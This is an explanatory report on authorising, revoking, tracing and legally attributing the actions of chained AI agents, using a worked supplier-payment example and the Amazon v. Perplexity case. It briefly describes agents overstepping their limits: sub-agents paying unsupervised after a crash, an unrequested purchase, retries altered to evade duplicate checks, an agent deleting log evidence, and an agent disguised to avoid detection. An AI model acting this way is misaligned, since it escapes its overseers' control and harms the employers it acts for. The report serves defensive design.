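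A token can also have a limited number of uses. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that keeps making 100 calls a second after losing its permission. With a 60-second token, 6,000 unauthorised calls went through. Periodic checks let 2,400 through, and revocation notices that took five seconds to arrive let 500 through. A token limited to 50 uses allowed 50, however fast the agent worked. The simulation's results largely follow from its own formulas, and Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity software. Limiting uses is still useful for fast agents, although several agents with separate tokens would each get 50 uses.

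The number of calls matters less for Dana, since a single late call could move 18,400 euros. Her employer might accept 5-minute tokens for reading mail but require a fresh query for every payment. Any renewal also has to check her current rights, because a token's short life offers no protection if the server just extends it.

Withdrawing approval must also invalidate tokens further down the chain. As in Asor's design, each crypto-bound token would refer to its parent, and the service would check the whole series. If the manager withdrew her approval, the service would then also reject the sub-agent's token, even if nobody had withdrawn that token separately.

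### When a stop command is not enough

Suppose Dana presses "stop". Her agent exits and the server withdraws its token, but the payment order is already in a queue at the bank and can still go through.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful stop don't prove that all the work has stopped. A cancellation reply confirms only that a service accepted or attempted the request. The end of a process doesn't show whether tasks it started elsewhere have ended. Withdrawing a token may not affect other credentials derived from it, or work that a service has already accepted. In both MCP and Agent2Agent, cancellation is a request for cooperation, so it doesn't guarantee that the underlying work ends.

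One proposal is to withdraw authority at its source and place a barrier at every service that could still act on it. Each service then accounts for work accepted before its barrier and messages still in transit. The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and a timeout never counts as "stopped". If the bank offers no way to block, query or expire an order, the result may have to remain "unknown".

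In the tests, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only used cancellation and in one that only withdrew authority at its source. Adding the barriers blocked the action in two other runs. The tests show the mechanism working, but they involved no outside services, so they don't show whether banks and other companies would support it.

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Suppose the payments sub-agent is waiting for the manager's approval when Dana's agent crashes. The approval arrives ten minutes later and the sub-agent pays, although nobody is supervising it.

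*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure to manage the agents' identities and life cycles. Its framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends that a supervisor pass any shutdown on to its sub-agents. It also recommends a maximum lifespan for each agent and limits on the number of sub-agents, their calls and their resource use.

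A crashed supervisor can't send a shutdown signal, so the lifespan limit has to end the sub-agent. The other limits reduce the damage until then. Reid and colleagues add that a permission change during a long task must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start can't detect it.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Shutting down every agent below Dana's would sometimes stop too much. Suppose the payments sub-agent also works for Tom, a colleague in purchasing. If Dana loses her right to make payments, the sub-agent should stop her payments and continue Tom's.

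VERA, the system by Liu, Yu and Jiang, represents delegations as arrows in a graph. Let reach(G) be the agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point by following arrows in graph G. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

An agent loses authority only if every path to it included the withdrawn arrow. The sub-agent keeps its authority through Tom, but an agent that only Dana's agent had authorised would lose it.

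In their main test, Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They also compared ways of withdrawing a delegation in 1,960 cases. Stopping the recipient and everything below it gave the correct result in 35.7% of cases. This method cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another delegation still authorised it. Searching only within the organisation that withdrew the delegation gave the correct result in 49.0% of cases. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation.

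VERA's rule was correct every time, but the same rule determined which answers counted as correct. The workflows were controlled examples, so the percentages don't show how common these errors are in practice.

The program has to calculate the effect of several withdrawals together. If Dana and Tom both lose their rights, removing either delegation alone leaves the sub-agent authorised through the other. A program that calculates each case separately and combines the results would therefore not stop the sub-agent. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed agents in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals.

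Finding the affected agents took about two milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents, and verifying the signed evidence took almost half a second. A service takes these steps when it receives notice of the withdrawal, not at every call. VERA relies on another system to deliver the notice.

The rule also assumes any one surviving path is enough. The Harlow payment needs both Dana's request and the manager's approval, so losing either one should stop it. A shared agent might also finish Dana's payment using the authority it still has from Tom. Zhu and Wang's design prevents this by recording which authority each piece of work depends on. The work can continue under another authority only after a new check confirms that authority covers it.

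### When the bank does not answer

At step 5, the sub-agent sends the payment order and the connection times out. The sub-agent can't tell whether the order never reached the bank or the bank paid and its reply was lost. If it sends the order again, Harlow may receive 36,800 euros.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt, like the order reference on the manager's approval:

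```
attempt 1:  key = order-5512   pay Harlow €18,400
            no reply
attempt 2:  key = order-5512   pay Harlow €18,400
            "already paid at 10:02", no new transfer
```

Zhou and Zhang point out that retries are harder to make safe with agents than with ordinary software. After a timeout, a model may change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. If the sub-agent tries two payments of 9,200 euros or uses a company card instead, the bank may treat these as new operations rather than retries.

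The gateway should therefore create the key from the order or invoice number and keep it outside the model's control. It also needs a record of the total paid on each invoice across all payment tools. If a payment attempt times out, the gateway could refuse any other payment on that invoice until the bank confirms what happened.

If the manager cancels her approval after the timeout, the gateway must block another attempt. The first payment may already have gone through, so the gateway must still be allowed to ask the bank whether it did. If the bank can recognise duplicates but can't report a payment's status, someone may have to check the account statement.

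### Two branches and one budget

Parallel branches can exceed a shared limit even if each checks it correctly. Suppose Dana's department has 20,000 euros left for the month. One branch of the chain is about to pay Harlow 18,400 euros while another is about to pay Brandt 15,000.

| Order of events | Harlow branch | Brandt branch | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads €20,000, check passes | | €20,000 |
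| 2 | | Reads €20,000, check passes | €20,000 |
| 3 | Pays €18,400 | | €1,600 |
| 4 | | Pays €15,000 | −€13,400 |

A second look at the balance just before each payment would make this less likely, but both branches could still look at the same moment. The remedy is the indivisible, or atomic, reservation that Zhou and Zhang propose. In a database, it can be a single command:

```
UPDATE budget
SET    available = available - 18400
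WHERE  department = 'purchasing'
AND    available >= 18400
```

If the Harlow branch runs the operation first, the balance falls to 1,600 euros. The same operation for Brandt then leaves the balance unchanged, and the gateway refuses that payment. All branches have to use the same database record, so an outage of that database stops them all. The employer could avoid this shared dependence by giving each branch 10,000 euros in advance, but then neither could pay its invoice.

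When the bank confirms a payment, the gateway marks the reserved money as spent. If the bank rejects the payment, the money becomes available again. Zhou and Zhang note that when the bank doesn't answer, releasing the money too soon could permit overspending, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. For a payment of 18,400 euros, it seems safer to hold the money until someone has confirmed whether the payment went through.

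### What can still be undone

A database can often cancel a half-finished set of changes as if none had happened. Dana's chain involves several companies, so stopping it halfway usually requires compensating actions, which are new operations that offset earlier ones. The software normally offsets the last completed step first and works backwards.

| Step | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
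| 1–3. Read mail, invoice and orders | Delete the agent's copies | Anything it has already passed on |
| 4. Buy the credit report | Ask for a refund and delete the report | The provider knows about the employer's interest in Harlow |
| 5. Pay Harlow | Cancel the order before the bank executes it, or ask Harlow to return the money | Harlow may refuse, and a thief probably would |
| 6. Update the ledger and forecast | Post a reversing entry and recalculate | Decisions someone has based on the old figures |
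| 7. Email Harlow | Send a correction | Harlow may have read the message |

Stopping a chain can itself cause problems. If it stops after the bank pays but before the accounting software posts the ledger entry, the books are wrong. Finishing step 6 would then be better than stopping.

Compensating actions also need authority. A sub-agent whose token has been withdrawn can't cancel its own payment, and restoring its full access would defeat the purpose of withdrawing the token. The employer could give a separate recovery program permission to cancel pending orders and post corrections, but not to make new payments. That program needs idempotency keys too, or it could post the same correction twice after a timeout.

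Delaying irreversible actions allows more of the chain to be undone. Railway waits 48 hours before deletions, and the employer's gateway could hold large payments for an hour. The email should go out only after the bank has confirmed the payment, because a later correction can't undo the disclosure of a credit score to Harlow.

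## Does the user's permission bind the owner of the service or data?

At step 4 of the Harlow chain, Dana's agent buys a credit report from an outside data provider. Even if her employer has an account there, the budget holder has approved the purchase and the agent's token is valid, the purchase can still break the provider's licence. The licence might let only named employees use the account and forbid them to use automated tools.

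Two separate consents matter here. Dana consents to the agent's use of her login, within her employer's rules. The provider consents to certain uses of its computers and data. Dana can't waive the terms of a licence that another company wrote, so her consent doesn't replace the provider's. Such a licence might contain these terms:

| Licence term | What happens in the chain | Who could permit it |
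|---|---|---|
| Only named employees may log in | The agent logs in as Dana | The provider |
| No automated access | A program requests the report | The provider |
| Internal use only | The agent may mention the score to Harlow | The provider |
| The customer pays for each report | The agent spends 30 euros | The employer |

An agent that breaks the licence can put the employer in breach of contract. Anti-hacking laws raise a harder problem, because they can make unauthorised use of a computer a crime. The question is whether Dana's permission to enter the provider's website also covers her agent. A US federal appeals court first ruled on a question of this kind in August 2026, in a dispute over shopping on Amazon.

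### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's own account at her request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

Amazon claims in its complaint, according to Retail Insight Network, that an earlier Perplexity tool had been placing orders since November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Amazon also says that it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity responded to its objections by releasing new versions to avoid detection.

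Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon accused Comet of disguising itself as Google's Chrome browser. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity had declined to use one that would reveal the Assistant. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to block Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

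The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a victim has to show:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation or went beyond it.
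3. The defendant obtained information as a result.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. The victim lost at least $5,000 in total within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that the order barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order also required Perplexity to destroy any Amazon data it had collected through Comet, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*.

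Chesney found that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a rival social network and accessed Facebook's computers with its users' consent. The court ruled that this consent was no longer enough after Facebook revoked Power's permission. Users controlled their own data and pages, but Facebook stored the data on its servers, so Power needed permission from both.

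Chesney delayed her injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could seek help from the appeals court. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit then paused the injunction for the length of the appeal. Amazon urged the judges to uphold it and called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

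### Why the location of the software mattered

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Its three judges concluded that Amazon would probably fail on the first element because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person".

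Calling the Assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it is. The judges answered this by following the communications between the computers:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

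Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly in this arrangement. The judges read "access" as entering the computer system itself, so sending instructions to a browser that then enters it did not count as access. They rejected the California claim for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges thought Congress had not meant to expose people to criminal charges for using an AI browser. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

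The location of the software separates this case from earlier ones and from many newer agents.

| Arrangement | What contacts the service? | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Power's own systems | Liable, because Facebook had revoked permission |
| BrandTotal, a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users | The user's browser | A district court declined to hold it liable for this collection |
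| Comet | The user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity | Amazon probably can't show access by Perplexity |
| An agent on its provider's own computers | The provider's computers | Open |

Agents of the last kind are already common. Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI supplies. If Dana's agent ran the same way, the credit report request would come from its vendor's servers, and an American data provider could argue that the vendor had accessed the provider's computers. If her employer ran the agent on its own machines, the argument would probably concern the employer's access instead.

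The judges warned that, under different facts, a company's control over its agent might count as access. They limited the ruling to the two anti-hacking laws and the evidence at this early stage. They predicted who would probably win without deciding the whole case, and they left contract and other claims open.

### What happened after the appeal

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

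In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Constantin describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling didn't end the case. Amazon still has to prove the remaining claims, and a finding that some version of the assistant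 works differently could lead to a different result.

### Whose permission should count?

Perplexity argues that a user's right to enter a site carries over to the software she chooses. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at an Amazon checkout. The company also argued that Amazon's reading would let platforms use criminal law against competing technology, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations.

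Two earlier cases support this position. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but his department forbade searches for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the "gates" to that part of the computer were up, meaning that he was entitled to access it. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download material for Oracle's licensed customers. Oracle's terms prohibited this method, but the Ninth Circuit held that it did not violate California's anti-hacking law, since the customers were allowed to have the material.

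The best reply is that a customer can pass on only the access she has. If the provider's licence allows Dana to read reports only in person, she has no right to automated access that she can pass on to her agent. *Van Buren* doesn't fully answer this, because the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. The service may also have good reasons to treat software differently from a person, such as fraud, security or the number of requests a program can make.

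Amazon wants the service to give its own consent. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson says that companies offering to buy from other businesses should act openly and respect a business's decision not to participate. She compares shopping agents with food-delivery apps, which take orders on behalf of restaurants. This view fits the provider at step 4 well, because the provider may have priced its reports for people who read them one at a time, and nobody asked it whether an agent could buy them in the middle of a payment.

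Requiring separate consent is much less attractive when criminal law enforces the requirement, because any large website could turn a customer's choice of browser into a possible offence by objecting to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes its brief with civil-liberties groups against such a broad reading of hacking law. Wu adds that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Amazon would face the same risk if every site could invoke hacking law by objecting.

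Wu, a former corporate lawyer, proposes a test based on whose task the agent is carrying out. A court would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has that user's right of access, whether the agent runs on the user's computer or on its provider's servers. The service could rebut the presumption by showing that the agent's provider had used the session for its own purposes. An agent that buys a report for Dana would normally inherit her access, but a provider that used her login to copy thousands of reports into its own database would not.

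This is a better long-term rule than one based on location, because moving an agent from a laptop to a server doesn't change what it does for the user. Its weakness is that the data provider can't see Dana's instruction, and a request for a report looks the same whether the report is for her or the vendor. Wu answers that the service can examine requests on its own servers and obtain further evidence during a lawsuit. That may settle a dispute afterwards, but the provider has to decide in a fraction of a second whether to release the report.

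The errand test is also unclear about steps that serve nobody's purpose. Dana didn't ask for a credit report, and the payment may not have needed one. Wu says that delegated authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the user's objective, so this purchase may fall outside it. But the vendor gained nothing from the mistake, and Wu's exception applies only when the provider pursues its own objectives. The unnecessary purchase would therefore keep its presumption under hacking law. That seems sensible for a criminal statute, but it doesn't show that Dana or the data provider approved the purchase.

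### What an owner can do without hacking law

Amazon can still set terms for its customers, as the Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote. Such terms mattered in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled in its favour on the CFAA. A district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

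| Remedy | Whom it can reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a licence or terms of service | Whoever accepted the terms | The agent's vendor may never have accepted them |
| Blocking software or closing an account | The agent or its user | An agent can look like an ordinary browser, and a closed account costs the owner a customer |
| Copyright | Anyone who unlawfully copies protected material | It protects the wording of a report, but not a bare fact such as a score of 41 |
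| Trespass to chattels, which means interference with someone's property | Whoever interferes with the computers | The owner usually has to show harm to the system |

European law can also protect a database in which someone has made a substantial investment. That right could help a provider against a vendor that systematically copied its reports, but probably not against Dana's single purchase.

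The provider's obvious remedy at step 4 is under contract, because her employer has accepted the provider's licence. The provider could suspend the account or claim damages. The employer might be able to recover its loss from the agent's vendor, depending on the contract between them. The user may therefore be the easiest party to sue, even if the vendor designed the agent's behaviour.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in comments on McCarthy's article that if Perplexity isn't responsible for the access, its users might be. He worries that people could face serious liability if they had to study the terms of every site before visiting it. But Amazon had made its objection clear, and he sees the argument for letting the law support such an objection. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had.

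Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that Muse violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords because it uses them from secure storage. Constantin's account doesn't resolve the dispute, but the block took effect without a court first having to decide who had accessed what.

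Other owners have invited agents to use their services on agreed terms. Wu describes Shopify's system for purchases by agents and a shared protocol from OpenAI and Stripe that lets shops sell through agents. Dana's data provider could similarly offer reports through a programming interface, with a separate licence for agents. The licence could state the price, the number of requests allowed and whether the agent may pass the report to anyone else. The employer's gateway could then enforce those limits before step 4.

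### When does an agent's contract bind its user?

Buying the report also creates a contract. Suppose the agent clicks "I agree" on terms that nobody at the company has read, and they commit the employer to three years of reports at 15,000 euros a year. Whether the employer is bound depends partly on agency law, which governs when one person can create legal obligations for another, called the principal.

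Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent to do, directly or by implication. It includes acts that are necessary or incidental to the task. If the budget holder tells Dana to buy one report for up to 30 euros, she has actual authority to accept the ordinary terms of that purchase, but not to sign a three-year subscription.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably relied on what the principal said or did. If the employer gives Dana a purchasing account, pays for her orders every month and doesn't tell the provider about her spending limit, the provider may reasonably assume that she can place similar orders. The misleading impression has to come from the employer, so Dana's own assurance that she has authority is not enough.

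These rules fit software awkwardly. Wu notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program has no legal rights or duties, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The software's click may count as a message from Dana or her employer, like an order from an automatic stock system. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed its actions.

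Similar facts matter on either side of the distinction. A court would need to decide whether the employer used the software for this kind of transaction and whether the provider could reasonably rely on the software's click.

| Purchase | Did the employer authorise it? | Could the provider reasonably rely on it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-euro report, within a spending rule | Yes | Yes | The employer must pay |
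| One report, against an internal rule unknown to the provider | No | Probably, if the employer has paid for similar orders | The employer probably must pay |
| A three-year subscription hidden in new terms | No | Doubtful, especially if the provider knows an agent accepted it | The employer has a good defence |
| A new account that the agent opened in the employer's name | No | Probably not, unless the employer did something to suggest approval | The employer probably isn't bound |

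These results are predictions from general principles and could vary between countries. The employer's later behaviour matters too. If staff learn about the unauthorised subscription and keep ordering reports under it, a court may decide that the company has ratified the contract, meaning accepted it after the fact.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law that covers unexpected actions by automated systems. It offers countries a rule that a party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the other party didn't expect it. The rule would suit the hidden subscription well, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it.

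The provider can reduce uncertainty by asking for proof of the agent's limits. An approval for one report at 30 euros, like the payment approvals described earlier, would make it hard for the provider to claim that it had relied on the agent's authority to subscribe for three years. Such limits could also harm Dana's employer, because a provider that receives a signed approval has a stronger claim to rely on everything within it. (The next section covers how records can prove what an approval contained.)

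### Personal data belongs to a separate set of rules

Dana's mailbox contains messages from people at Harlow who never agreed to let her agent read them. If Harlow is a sole trader, the credit report may also contain personal data about its owner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR protect these people even when Dana and the data provider both approve the agent's actions.

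A central rule, purpose limitation, requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. The agent can search business email to identify an invoice because the company probably keeps that email partly to handle supplier payments. If the agent also uses the messages to rank Harlow's employees by how quickly they reply, the employer must justify that new purpose.

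European law provides several factors for judging a new purpose, including its connection with the original one, the context, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the people concerned. Britain kept the basic rule after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets out when a further use counts as compatible. Under both systems, the decision depends on more than whether an employee had access to the data, so a valid mailbox token does not settle whether the agent may reuse what it finds.

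Responsibility depends on who makes the decisions. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. For the Harlow payment, the employer is probably the controller and the agent's vendor is probably its processor. The data provider is probably a controller of its own database. The employer keeps its responsibility when a model chooses the individual steps, because the model isn't a legal person.

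A vendor that starts using Dana's messages for its own purposes, such as building a marketing database, becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis, and Dana's request to pay an invoice doesn't provide one. The distinction resembles Wu's errand test but applies to each use of the data, so a vendor can be a processor when it helps pay Harlow and a controller when it keeps the same email for its own project.

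An AI product can handle data in ways its users don't think they have allowed. In a US lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026, two Californians allege that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company the full addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. They allege this happened even when users hadn't opened the Assistant, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. The claims, made under American privacy laws, are unproven, and the complaint doesn't establish what Perplexity did with the data.

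Dana's employer therefore needs an agreed purpose, as well as an access rule, for each data source. The gateway could let the agent read supplier email for payments but block that email from being sent to a tool that trains models. The contract with the vendor should contain the same limit, since the gateway can't control copies the vendor already holds. The employer also has to be able to delete or correct personal data the agent has stored, including notes it made from an email and copies it passed to sub-agents.

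## What records show who authorised each step?

Suppose that in November an auditor finds October's transfer of 18,400 euros on the employer's bank statement and asks who authorised it. If the payments software uses a shared service account, its log might contain a single line:

```
10:02:14   finance-service   bank.transfer   EUR 18400.00   OK
```

This short log doesn't show who authorised the payment, and it would look the same if a planted instruction had caused the transfer. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls like this, which have a valid credential but can't be traced to a task that a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it appears legitimate.

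A linked log numbers every step and names the step before it:

```
step    follows   actor                 action                   decision
R-318   -         Dana                  "Pay the open Harlow..." -
1       R-318     Dana's agent          search mail              allow
2       1         Dana's agent          read invoice             allow
3       2         Dana's agent          query purchase orders    allow
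4       3         Dana's agent          buy credit report        allow
5a      4         Dana's agent          hand over payment        allow
5b      5a        payments sub-agent    transfer EUR 18400.00    allow
6       5b        accounting software   post ledger entry        allow
7       5a        Dana's agent          email Harlow             allow
```

The auditor can start at 5b and follow the second column up to Dana's sentence.

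### What each step has to record

The full entry for the transfer needs nine fields:

| Field | Entry for step 5b | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | R-318 | Which instruction the step belongs to |
| Parent step | 5a | Which step started it |
| Principals | Finance manager, Dana, Dana's agent, payments sub-agent | Whose authority was behind it |
| Credential | Token T-904, valid until 10:05 | Whether the token covered the transfer |
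| Arguments | Harlow, account ending in 2046, €18,400 | Whether the payment matches the invoice and the supplier database |
| Rule applied | Supplier payments, version 12, with approval A-77 | Why the gateway released the call |
| Decision | Allow | Whether the check passed |
| Result | Paid, bank reference B-5521 | Whether the money left the account |
| Time | 10:02:14 | Whether the approval was still valid |

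The rule needs a version number because finance staff may have changed it by November. The credential field should contain the token's number and never the token itself, which a thief could use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also suggests recording the environment in which the agent ran. At PocketOS, that field would have shown a task in the test environment deleting production data.

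Records of refused calls need the same fields as records of permitted ones. One of Surapani and colleagues' test scenarios requires the log to include an attempt to forward an email, whether or not the gateway blocked it. They also want the user to see a readable version of each refusal, so that she can confirm it, allow the action once or narrow the agent's permissions.

The parent field identifies the previous step but not the text that influenced the call. If the account number came from the invoice, the transfer also depends on step 2. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording such links too, though a long task can produce a large graph that is slow to search. One compromise is to keep full links only for high-risk actions.

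An agent that can edit the log could remove the evidence of its own mistake. A common protection is to calculate a fingerprint of each record that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is a function that turns any text into a short code. If someone alters record 3, its code changes, and so does every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the employer should regularly store the latest code somewhere the agents and their administrators can't change it.

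Complete logs also contain sensitive material, such as Dana's messages and the credit report. The employer could keep this material in a separate store and put only its fingerprints in the log. It could then delete an email without breaking the sequence of codes.

### How one identifier travels through several systems

A linked log is hard to produce because several programs write its entries, and they can join their records only if the records share an identifier. Software engineers already use shared identifiers to find faults in systems made of many services, a method called distributed tracing.

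W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a short line that each program adds to its web requests. With the standard's own example values, two successive requests in the Harlow chain might contain:

```
agent to sub-agent:    00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
sub-agent to gateway:  00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
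```

The long number identifies the whole trace, and every program passes it on unchanged. The shorter number after it identifies the caller's current operation, so each program replaces it with the number of its own operation. A tracing tool collects all records with the same long number and uses the short ones to work out which operation started which. The standard forbids personal information in this line, so the employer needs a separate, protected record that connects the long number to Dana's request.

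The link between records often breaks when a request passes to another company. The bank may discard the incoming number and start a new trace, partly because an outsider could use the number to link several requests from one customer. W3C permits such restarts but wants them to be rare. Even if the bank kept the number, the bank's logs would stay with the bank. If the employer sends its order number with the payment and stores the bank's reference, the two companies can match their records during a dispute.

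Prasad and colleagues propose putting a workflow identifier in the access token. The authorisation server creates it once at the start and preserves it through every later token exchange. Signing the token protects the identifier against alteration, whereas anyone can copy or invent a tracing number. The design has no way to find or merge parallel branches, so an auditor must still piece them together.

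The number can also be lost in a queue. Suppose the bank's confirmation waits in a queue until the accounting software collects it. The W3C standard covers web requests, so the queue needs its own way to carry the number. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, explains that a request that passes through several services and a queue can appear as one connected trace if each part passes the number on, or as unrelated pieces if not. If the queue drops the number, the ledger entry at step 6 looks like the start of a new chain.

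A follow-on operation can also have more than one cause. A cash forecast that runs at midnight may use 40 ledger entries from that day, including Harlow's. A single parent field can't record them all, so the forecasting software has to list every entry it used.

Tracing tools may also leave out records on purpose, because storing every request costs too much. They often save only a sample, such as one in 100. If seven programs each independently recorded half of their requests, all seven would record the same chain only once in 128 times (2⁷ = 128). Sampling is reasonable for finding slow software, but a record of who authorised payments has to cover every payment.

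### When a list of names is not proof

The principals field in the linked log might come from the token's nested list of actors. That list can be weak evidence even when it names everyone in the right order, because the authorisation server writes all of it. The server's signature on the token proves that the server issued the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that each named agent took part. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, warns that a compromised or dishonest server could name an agent that never authorised the delegation.

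The remedy in several 2026 proposals to the IETF is to sign each entry separately. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the record of the hand-over at step 5 could look like this:

```json
{
  "delegator_id": "danas-agent",
  "delegatee_id": "payments-subagent",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1791367260,
  "scope": "payments",
  "operation_summary": "Pay Harlow, order 5512",
  "root_evidence_ref": "R-318",
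  "delegator_signature": "(made with the key of Dana's agent)",
  "as_signature": "(made with the authorisation server's key)"
}
```

Both signatures cover the six fields above them. A compromised server can't invent the hand-over without the agent's key, and the agent's operator can't easily deny it later. The `root_evidence_ref` field points an auditor to Dana's original consent.

The service that receives the token verifies the server's signature on every record and should verify the agent's signature if there is one. It also checks that the agent that received authority in one record is the agent that passed it on in the next. (In the June version, the formula for this check compares the wrong agents, although the explanation beside it is correct.) An agent can't hide a hand-over by deleting the record of it, because the server also signs the whole token.

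The server's signature is mandatory, but the delegating agent's is only recommended. A company that leaves out the agent's signature has to trust the server completely. The agent's signature adds little if the same server stores the agents' keys, since anyone who took over that server could produce both signatures.

In McGuinness's design, the agent joining the chain signs, rather than the agent handing over the work. The payments sub-agent would sign a statement that it acts for Dana and that its token is for use at the bank. This is good evidence that the sub-agent took part, but it covers only the service and resource, not the payee or the amount. It also protects only services that require such statements, because a dishonest server can issue a token without them. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds signed receipts that record which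 server added each agent.

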